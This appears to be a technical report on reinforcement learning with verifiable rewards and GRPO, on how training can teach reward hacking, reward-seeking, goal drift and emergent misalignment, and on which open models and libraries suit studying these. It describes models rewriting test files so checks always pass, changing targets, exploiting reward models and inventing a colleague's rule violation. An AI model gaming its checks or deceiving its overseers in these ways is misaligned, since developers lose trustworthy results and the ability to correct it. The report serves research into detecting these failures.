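# Open reasoning models and open reinforcement learning software in the study of misalignment that arises during training

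## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works and how it can teach the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts tasks whose results a computer program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a programming exercise with tests. The training software then adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that passed more likely. RLVR is part of post-training, the stage in which developers take a model that only continues text and teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3*.

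The method simplifies an older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network (the reward model) learns from people's preferences how to score answers. Lambert and colleagues kept the older objective but replaced the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks each answer and, in their case, gives a reward of 10 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. They trained on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction following. The Chinese company DeepSeek took the idea much further. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of its reasoning model, reports that an experimental version, R1-Zero, which had no other post-training, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces an estimate by the firm SemiAnalysis that post-training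 and reinforcement learning now take 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power, up from 5% at the start of 2024.

DeepSeek preferred a program to a learned judge partly because learned judges are easy to fool. Its researchers had seen models exploit neural reward models in large runs, and in the final stage of R1's training they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. A verifier avoids that weakness, but it rewards only what it checks (what researchers call the proxy reward), and the designer may have wanted something more (the true reward). *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the verifier in mathematics and code as exact, whereas *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) treats verifiers as imperfect proxies. The first description is nearly right for a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer, but for code it holds only if the tests cover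 the whole task and the model cannot change them.

### From task to weight update

A run starts with an existing model and an environment, which is a set of tasks together with the tools, files and verifier used for them. At each step, the software draws a batch of tasks and has the model attempt each one several times. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, contains the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before its answer), the answer and any commands the model issued. The attempts differ because the software samples the model's words with some randomness. The verifier scores each rollout, and an algorithm compares the scores and slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This makes the tokens (word fragments) in the better rollouts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. The updated model then attempts the next batch. R1-Zero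 trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question.

The algorithm DeepSeek used is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network of about the same size as the model to predict how much reward to expect, and that network takes up a good deal of memory. GRPO does without it and uses the other rollouts for the same task as the yardstick. If a group of *G* rollouts earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

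$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is positive if its reward is above its group's average and negative if it is below. Every token in the rollout receives that same advantage.

The second ingredient is a limit on how much one batch can change the model. For each token the software computes a ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, the token's probability under the model it is updating divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. It also computes a clipped ratio $\bar\rho_{i,t}$, which is the same number cut off at $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The token's score is then

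$$L_{i,t}=\min(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model. Training maximises the average of these scores, taken first over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts of the group and over the tasks. With $\varepsilon$ at the common value of 0.2, a token in a successful rollout that had a probability of 0.01 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.012. The next batch can raise it again, so clipping slows a change down without ruling it out.

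The last term is the KL penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates it at each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

which is zero where the two models agree and positive elsewhere. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty tied the model to its own recent past more than to its starting point.

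Lambert and colleagues found that a lower $\beta$ let their models move further from the starting model, and that greater distance usually went with lower average scores across their evaluations. The penalty therefore offers some protection, but it applies to good and bad changes alike, and to the written reasoning as much as to the answer. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, training now often uses little or no KL term.

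*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets improbable tokens gain probability faster. It also discards tasks on which all rollouts pass or all fail, and averages the objective over tokens instead of rollouts, which gives long rollouts more weight.

### Four rollouts, one of them a cheat

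*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment that shows where this arithmetic goes wrong. The model receives some numbers and a target and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It can edit two files. `solution.py` holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and `test.py` holds the function that checks the result.

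Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7, the target is 22, and the model makes four attempts. The first writes 3 × 5 + 7, which is correct. The second rewrites the checking function so that it always returns True. The third and fourth try to solve the problem but get the wrong answer. The verifier runs the tests and gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and GRPO reinforces the cheating rollout as much as the honest solution. *FIPO* (2026) points out that credit is uniform across a rollout, whatever each step contributed. The tokens with which the model decided to open the test file therefore gain as much as the ones with which it did the multiplication. If the cheat is short, each of its tokens gains more, because GRPO averages within each rollout before it averages across rollouts.

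Although the two passing answers have the same advantage, the update on this puzzle favours cheating over honest attempts. The three honest attempts have an average advantage of −1/3, while the one cheat has an advantage of +1.

If the puzzle is harder and all three honest attempts fail, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the cheat's advantage rises to about +1.73. In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used, a lone passing rollout would have an advantage of about +3.87. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. A task that the model can pass only through a rare cheat belongs to the second group.

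When none of the rollouts passes, all advantages are zero, so training cannot reinforce a cheat that the model never tries. When all of them pass by cheating, the advantages are also zero, so the reward does not push the model back towards solving the puzzle.

### Hacking, seeking, drifting and spreading

The second rollout above is a case of *reward hacking*, which means earning the proxy reward without doing the intended task. Khalifa and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses the term for a whole run in which the training reward goes up while the true objective goes down. The two definitions can disagree, because a run may contain hundreds of individual hacks while the model also gets better at the real task. The rollout definition is also imperfect, since it includes a wrong answer that a lax verifier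 accepted by accident and excludes a rollout in which the model tampered with the tests and then solved the puzzle anyway.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has some concept of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it thinks that grader will reward. A model can hack its reward without doing this. They mention an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to hit targets for points and never finished the race. Nothing suggests that the agent had a concept of reward.

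In the puzzle, overriding the checking function could be a similar habit. Researchers could test this by making the model believe that the tests are irrelevant and that a reviewer will grade the code's readability. A reward-seeker would then leave the tests alone and tidy its code, while a model acting out of habit would keep editing `test.py`. A reward-seeker is harder to detect when it believes it can't fool the verifier, because it then writes 3 × 5 + 7, as a well-meaning model would. Højmark and colleagues stress that behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

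*Goal drift* is a change during training in what the model's choices aim at, as distinct from a newly learned trick. Suppose the researchers save copies of the puzzle model during training (checkpoints) and then make `test.py` read-only. An early checkpoint that had learned only to edit that file goes back to arithmetic. A late checkpoint changes the target in `solution.py` from 22 to 15 and submits 3 + 5 + 7, and if the researchers lock that line too, it looks for another file that decides the outcome. The late checkpoint's choices seem to aim at passing by any means, although a model that had learned enough separate tricks would look much the same. Because reward-seeking is a property of a single checkpoint, a rise in it between checkpoints is one form of goal drift. Højmark and colleagues report such a rise on some tasks during the training of OpenAI's o3.

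*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow fault. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trace the term to Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws and found that it then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. In the puzzle model, emergent misalignment would appear in tasks that have nothing to do with test files. In one of Jose and Stastny's scenarios, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human portfolio manager is caught breaking the rules. The model then has the opportunity to invent a violation. A model that fakes its test results but would never invent a violation by a colleague is a reward hacker, but on this evidence it does not show emergent misalignment.

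"Goal drift" also has another meaning in the literature. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, use it for an agent that gradually departs from its instructions during one long task. They placed models in a simulated investment firm, told them for instance to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and then sent them emails and news articles that favoured profit. Their main score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that goes to stocks fitting the instructed goal. If an agent invests 80% in such stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the most difficult setting, though every model drifted to some extent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent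 agents withstand such pressure well but often drift when they continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed.

The weights never change in these experiments. The drift comes from the text the agent has accumulated, so starting a new conversation removes it. Drift over training is stored in the weights and is present from the start of every new conversation. Only studying drift over training can show what reinforcement learning does to a model's aims.

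### What a study of training needs

Researchers who have only a finished model can establish that it cheats, how often, and under which prompts. They have to run the training themselves, preferably more than once, to establish when the cheating began and whether reinforcement learning produced it or merely brought out something from earlier training. Jose and Stastny trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B five times on coding problems that it could cheat on, under identical conditions and without any countermeasure. The resulting models' overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. A researcher who ran the training only once could have gotten a score at either end of that range and drawn a different conclusion about how serious the problem was.

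Researchers can use checkpoints to find when a model's behaviour changed. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack, which cannot be determined from the final model alone. Checkpoints can also reveal changes that later partly reverse. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) followed four models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given example answers. It found that some measures, including sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), worsened early and then partly recovered. The models' internal representations kept moving away from the starting point even while the behaviour improved, so the models did not return to their original state. Under RLVR the same measures stayed comparatively stable, which the study could show only because it examined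 intermediate checkpoints there too.

Individual rollouts matter because the average reward curve looks equally good whether the model is solving the task or faking it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* observes that most research infers hacking from later tests, held-out problems or anecdotes, since no true reward is available for each rollout. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a task whose true reward is easy to compute. They withhold it from training and use it only to check which of the passing rollouts actually solved the task.

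The remaining requirement is a control run on the same tasks with the loophole closed. Reinforcement learning changes a model in many ways, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of cheating from the rest. Jose and Stastny patched every known vulnerability in their environment and trained the same model on it. They found that misalignment rose around the time the hacking began, and that runs which never learned to hack showed no such rise. Some of their models had first been trained on invented articles that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and these models scored worse on one misalignment test before any reinforcement learning. Without this earlier test as a baseline, researchers would have wrongly attributed the worse scores to cheating.

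Groups that cannot afford to repeat a training run can still study it if the researchers who ran it share their code and data. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, released the code and some of the checkpoints and rollouts from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

When OpenAI presented o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, people outside the company had no open model of that kind to study. They could send o1 questions, but they could not download its weights or an earlier checkpoint, or retrain it with a loophole in the reward closed, and they did not know its training recipe. According to *DAPO*, OpenAI's announcement concealed the key technical details, as did DeepSeek's later report. The basic algorithm was already public, since *DeepSeekMath* had described GRPO in February 2024. *Tülu 3*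 followed in November with open code, data and intermediate checkpoints for RLVR, but the gains from RLVR were modest. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school arithmetic problems from 84.3% to 87.6%.

Knowing the GRPO formula was not enough to match DeepSeek's results. When the *DAPO* team first applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it scored 30 points on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same model. The team then changed the algorithm and the treatment of overlong answers, and reached 50 points in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. It published the code and data in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1's weights.

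## Choosing a model to start from

Any model a researcher downloads has already learned from text that someone else chose, and usually from post-training too. This history affects how easily the model learns to cheat, and it limits what researchers can conclude from comparing the model before and after a new training run. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the first strong reasoning models that outside groups could download. The company described how it had made them but left out much of what others would need to repeat the work.

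### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek built both R1-Zero and R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from this base model, because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The prompt only instructed the model to reason and then answer, in marked sections. The model earned equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for following the format, neither of which depended on the content of its reasoning.

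Changes in R1-Zero's reasoning are therefore unusually good evidence of what this kind of training does by itself. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during the run. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The model also mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought, which DeepSeek attributes to the base model having been trained mostly on those two languages.

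R1 went through more stages of training. DeepSeek took correct and readable solutions from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, and used another of its models to rewrite more in the same way. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples and then ran reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 examples, went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on those, and ran reinforcement learning a second time. To stop the language mixing, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this worked but slightly reduced coding performance. In the second round of reinforcement learning, a learned safety model scored R1's full responses to general prompts, including the reasoning.

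Two aspects of R1's training matter to anyone who reads its reasoning for signs of intent. R1 tends to write "I", whereas R1-Zero more often uses "we" or no pronoun, and DeepSeek attributes R1's vivid style mainly to heuristics that its engineers designed. R1's training also rewarded reasoning that a safety judge accepted. R1-Zero's reasoning is harder to read, but neither the heuristics nor the safety judge influenced it.

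DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because the model being trained could exploit them, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. Its published example of exploitation involves the reward model that scored helpfulness. During training, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, fell.

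The release also included six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by distillation, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% for the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The distilled models are convenient for small groups, but they have habits copied from R1. If one of them cheats early in a new training run, a researcher has to ask whether it had already learned to cheat before the run.

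DeepSeek published the models' weights and the code for running them, but not the code that trained them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the report published in *Nature*, includes samples of the training data and statistics on the rest. A later revision of the preprint announces the release of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data but has "xxx" where the address should be. The list of released weights also omits the three intermediate versions of R1 whose scores the report gives. Outsiders can compare R1-Zero with its base model, but they can't find out when in the 10,400 training steps a behavior appeared.

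### Attempts to rebuild R1

Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, started a project called Open-R1 within days. Elie Bakouch, one of its researchers, explained in Kowatek's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) that the lack of training code and instructions made it hard to study R1 in depth, let alone steer its behaviour. The team hoped to replicate R1 in a few weeks, partly on a cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 processors. SourcePulse's *open-r1 by huggingface* describes a three-stage plan to distil data from R1, reproduce the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and take a base model through the whole training sequence.

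Hugging Face's announcement, *Open-R1*, introduced a project and did not claim a reproduction, a point clarified in reply to readers who objected that there was nothing yet to evaluate. The project later published scripts for fine-tuning and GRPO. According to Skila's *huggingface/open-r1*, it also released datasets, including one with 220,000 mathematical reasoning traces. Such traces help others imitate a reasoning model, but they do not show how reinforcement learning changed one.

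*DAPO* came closer to reproducing the reinforcement learning itself, with an open run on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had also used. Repeating R1-Zero at full size would be much more expensive. DeepSeek used 512 H800 processors for about 198 hours and puts the cost at $202,000, excluding earlier experiments.

### The models on offer in late 2026

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, had taken a more open approach before R1 appeared. For Tülu 3, the project that gave RLVR its name in November 2024, it released a checkpoint from each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers) and RLVR. These checkpoints let outsiders attribute a change to a particular stage. Lambert and colleagues report that the largest version's score on a set of competition mathematics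 problems fell from 63.4 to 59.9 during DPO and then rose to 67.3 during RLVR. Its average safety score fell from 87.7 to 85.5 and then rose to 86.7. Someone with only the first and last checkpoints would see a small loss of safety and might blame reinforcement learning, which recovered part of what DPO had lost.

However, Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data Meta has not published. Ai2 publishes the training data for its own Olmo models. It released Olmo 2 in the same month as Tülu 3, with weights, data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the family Ai2 added a year later, which includes reasoning models. The table compares Olmo 3 with the other usual candidates. Its last column relies mainly on the timelines in Lambert's October lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026).

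| Model | Parameters | Training it already carries | Newer release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2, November 2025) | 7 and 32 billion | The researcher can choose: base, SFT, DPO or RLVR checkpoint | Olmo 3.1, with longer reinforcement learning |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, April 2025) | 0.6 to 235 billion | Undisclosed data; base versions for some sizes only | Qwen3.5 (February 2026) |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | About 20 and 120 billion | Fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning; no base version | None listed |
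| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, January 2026) | About 1 trillion | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on undisclosed data | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |

Olmo 3 allows the widest range of tests. Ai2 published the data for every stage, the training code, the logs and the intermediate checkpoints. A researcher can run the same cheatable task on the base model and on the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning to find out which stage made cheating more likely. If the model produces a suspicious trick, the researcher can search the training data for it. Researchers have already used Olmo 3 in a test of reward-seeking. It is also a capable reasoning model. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, against 70.9% for Qwen 3 32B, though it did worse on graduate-level science questions (57.5% against 67.3%).

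For studies of reinforcement learning without earlier post-training, Ai2 also offers Olmo 3 RL-Zero. These 7-billion-parameter models were trained with RLVR directly from the base model, on mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture. They resemble R1-Zero but are about a hundredth of its size. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the last part of the base model's pretraining (often called midtraining) to prepare it for later training. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's training data also contained many reasoning traces, as well as some web pages full of answers by OpenAI's models. With Olmo 3, though, researchers can look up exactly what the base model was trained on.

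The Qwen family is the most practical choice for many groups. It comes in many sizes under a permissive licence, and so much published work uses it that new results are easy to compare with older ones. But Alibaba has not released the family's training data or a base version of Qwen 3 32B. Researchers can measure what a new training run adds to that model, but they can't separate the effects of Alibaba's post-training from those of pretraining.

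OpenAI's gpt-oss has the same gap at every size. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those it used for o4-mini, so the model is suitable for studying what further training does to a model that has already been through a leading American laboratory's reinforcement learning. It is also useful to compare with Qwen 3, because the two learn to cheat in different ways.

The largest Chinese models, such as Kimi K2.5 and its successor K3, are closer in ability to the best closed models, and a small group can test them for an existing tendency to cheat without training them. But Kimi K2.5 is 1.5 times the size of the model behind R1-Zero, so most universities could not run a training study on it with several repeated runs and controls. DeepSeek's V4 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, both from 2026, have also replaced the models that outside researchers studied in 2025. Lambert's list of key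 research models includes no fully open model newer than Olmo 3, which remains the standard choice when access to the training data matters.

How small a model can be depends on the behaviour under study. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The company advises others to use large models. But it also got Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, whereas Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%, so a model's earlier training evidently matters as well as its size. Overwriting a test file is also far easier than solving an AIME problem, so a model too weak for a study of reasoning may still be good enough for a study of simple cheats, though it would be a poor choice for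 studying whether a model reasons about its grader. Groups that want to try out a design with little compute can use even smaller models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses a one-billion-parameter member of the older Olmo 2 family, for which Ai2 released checkpoints from the base to the final model.

### Improvement under random and wrong rewards

A model's earlier training can also make reinforcement learning appear to teach something it did not. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1, and giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models mostly gained little or nothing from the wrong-answer and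 random rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to the clipping in GRPO's objective. The rewards themselves favour neither correct nor wrong solutions, since both are equally likely to score above their group's average and so have an expected advantage of zero. But clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the upper limit is 1.08, which a probability cannot reach, and the lower limit is 0.72. Random pushes upward therefore always count, but pushes downward stop counting once the probability has fallen below 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the limits are 0.012 and 0.008, and both can apply. Over many updates, the choices that the model already favoured become still more likely.

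That helps only if the favoured choices are good. Qwen2.5-Math often worked through mathematics problems by writing Python code, which it could not run, and its answers were more often correct when it did so. This habit appeared in about 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even under spurious rewards. Models without a similarly useful habit had nothing for the training to strengthen.

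A competing explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and repeated the training with several kinds of reward. Some rewards were random, some were given only for wrong answers, and some were given for matching an incorrect answer that the model often gave. On the new problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

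This is strong evidence that memorised questions inflated the original numbers. It doesn't show that memory accounts for all of the gain, because the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for long calculations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) partly supports the clipping account. It finds that random rewards mainly change the entropy of the model's output, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. The paper's training problems do not appear among the sources that Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math, but that list may be incomplete, and clean training problems do not rule out leaked test questions.

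*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation as the explanation and looks for the network layers where training with spurious rewards activates it. Its method partly assumes this explanation, because it counts any question that the model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards as leaked. A question that the model had really learned to solve would also be counted as leaked.

Rulin Shao also worked on Olmo 3, and its designers cite the problem as a reason for building RL-Zero. They removed from its training prompts anything that overlapped with the model's pretraining and midtraining data. Ettinger and colleagues also point to work in which correcting the prompt template improved scores more than reinforcement learning did. A base model tested with an unsuitable template looks weaker than it is, so researchers then credit reinforcement learning with gains that a better prompt would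 have produced.

### Why one model family is not enough

The same mistake is possible in a study of cheating. Suppose a Qwen model edits its test file in 5% of rollouts at the start of a run and 60% at the end. The reward for cheating may have taught it to do this, or training may have strengthened a habit that would have developed under almost any reward. A second run in the same environment with random rewards would help to distinguish these explanations. If cheating rises there too, the loophole in the verifier can't be the whole cause.

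Such a control still tests only one model, with its own tendencies, so a claim about reinforcement learning in general needs results from at least two model families. A group that ran the spurious-rewards experiments only on Qwen could have concluded that reward quality hardly matters, and a group that ran them only on Llama would have missed the effect. If results differ between families, they are still informative, but they are findings about particular models until someone identifies which difference between the models explains the results.

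The two families also need to have been trained differently. The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 both learned from the same 800,000 examples, so a cheat that appears in both may come from R1. Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 are a better pair for a small group, because both come in sizes small enough for it to train and it can search Olmo's published training data for earlier examples of the behaviour.

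## Choosing the training software and budgeting a run

Once researchers have chosen a model, they need software to run the training loop. Most start from a free library and change the parts that matter for their experiment. The library limits how large a model they can train and affects how many times they can repeat a run on their budget. Training software can also fail without an error message, and researchers can mistake some of these failures for findings about the model.

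### What happens in each training step

A reinforcement learning library coordinates two main programs, an inference engine and a trainer. The inference engine, usually the open-source vLLM, generates the rollouts quickly by handling many requests at once. The verifier then scores the rollouts, and the trainer uses the scores to compute the advantages and update the weights. If the task involves code, the verifier runs the model's program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can't damage anything else. After each update, the library copies the new weights to the inference engine so that the next rollouts come from the current model.

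Generation usually takes longest, because a model writes one token at a time. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates that generating 512 rollouts on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) takes about 3 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model writing 2,000 tokens per rollout, and about 3.7 hours for a 32-billion-parameter model writing 32,000 tokens per rollout. GRPO makes the delay worse, because the software can't compute advantages for a group until the group's slowest rollout has finished.

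The easiest way to speed up a run is therefore to keep the answers short. In a late 2025 project on reward hacking, Aria Wong limited Qwen3-4B to 1,536 tokens and turned off its thinking mode. Runs like these can show whether a model learns to cheat, but they leave little written reasoning to examine.

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports separate timings for each stage of training Llama 2 models with the older PPO algorithm and a learned reward model. With 7 billion parameters and 16 GPUs, a pass over 1,024 prompts took 471 seconds: 263 for generation, 171 for weight updates, 33 for scoring and 4 for copying the weights. At 70 billion parameters, copying took 2.5% of the total. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), however, reports that moving a 70-billion-parameter model's 140 gigabytes of weights in OpenRLHF can take up to 36.4% of each iteration. The two papers present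 competing systems, and such timings depend heavily on the hardware, so a group should time a few steps on its own machines before setting a budget.

The verifier can also delay a run. Wong recommends at least 32 processor cores for her environment, because the speed of a run depends on how many programs the machine can test at once. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) tested several large training setups. A run with 960 simultaneous rollouts exceeded the limits of the team's sandbox account, so some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour to start.

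### TRL, verl and OpenRLHF

TRL is Hugging Face's library and the oldest of the three. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes a policy of repeating code instead of sharing it between methods, so that someone who wants to change GRPO can find most of its code in one place. verl is the public version of HybridFlow, which ByteDance developed with the University of Hong Kong. In verl, a single controlling program sets the order of the steps and separate code distributes each model over many GPUs, so a researcher can change the algorithm without rewriting the distributed code.

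OpenRLHF came out a few months before HybridFlow. It was among the first libraries to combine vLLM with Ray, a program that assigns work to GPUs across many machines. According to Chen and colleagues, several OpenRLHF maintainers later developed other popular libraries, including verl. Xibin Wu co-wrote the papers that introduced OpenRLHF and verl.

| | TRL | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Hugging Face; first code over six years old | ByteDance and University of Hong Kong, 2024 | Open-source team with engineers from several Chinese companies, 2024 |
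| Simplest setup | One GPU | Ray and an inference engine | Ray |
| Scale | Several machines, but no built-in way to split single layers across GPUs | Tested at 671 billion parameters | Designed for 70 billion parameters and more |
| LoRA (explained below) | Yes, also on compressed models | Yes | Yes, also on compressed models |
| Where it can send measurements | Any common tracking service | Four services | Two services |

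Most of the ratings in the table come from Hugging Face, which develops TRL and so has an interest in how it compares. Hugging Face also reports 3 million downloads of TRL a month, against about 102,000 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. That gap exaggerates the difference in use among researchers, because other popular packages install TRL automatically. On GitHub, verl had slightly more stars (users' bookmarks) than TRL.

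Two of the main studies of reward hacking departed from the table's suggestion of TRL for small models and verl for large ones. Wong used verl for a model with 4 billion parameters, and the UK AI Security Institute used TRL for four models, the largest of them gpt-oss-120b. Both changed the library considerably. Wong wrapped her own code around verl and kept a fixed copy of the version she used. The institute changed how TRL schedules generation and copies weights. For a group with good engineers, familiarity with a library may matter more than its official limits.

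None of the three can measure cheating on its own, because a tracking service records only what the training code sends it. The institute added its own measures to TRL, including the share of rollouts that contain hacks and a text search for hacking terms in the chain of thought. Hugging Face writes that training is "still too often driven by vibes" and plans automatic warnings for TRL, including one for when the rewards within a group are nearly identical. Researchers would still have to read the rollouts to learn whether the model was failing, succeeding or cheating in all of them.

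### Training fewer weights, and training without waiting

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory that training needs. The software freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to some of its weight matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the addition. The rank $r$ is small, so $B$ and $A$ contain far fewer numbers than $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, the value Wong used, $B$ and $A$ together have about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

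The trainer then stores gradients and optimizer data only for this small addition (the adapter), and the library copies only the adapter to the inference engine. The UK institute's adapters were small enough to send through a shared network disk without a noticeable delay. Adapters also make convenient checkpoints, since hundreds of them fit in the space of a few full models.

The risk is that an adapter can't represent every change that full training could make. Hu and colleagues warn that LoRA can reduce performance. A study that uses it may therefore underestimate what reinforcement learning does to a model, or the model may find a different route to the same reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, which trained models to explain automated access decisions, provides a little evidence on adapter size. A flawed verifier lowered the model's true reward by 0.084 points with an adapter of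 1.3 million parameters and by 0.083 with one of 7.3 million. This suggests that the size of a small adapter made little difference on that task, but it doesn't show what would have happened with full training.

Asynchronous training saves time instead of memory. In a synchronous run, the trainer is idle during generation and the inference engine is idle during the update. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues describe the simplest alternative, which puts the two programs on separate GPUs. While the trainer trains on the first batch, the inference engine generates the second with the old weights, so each batch is one update out of date. Their library, prime-rl, also replaces the weights in the middle of a rollout, so a single answer may contain text from several versions of the model. The software discards rollouts that involve too many versions.

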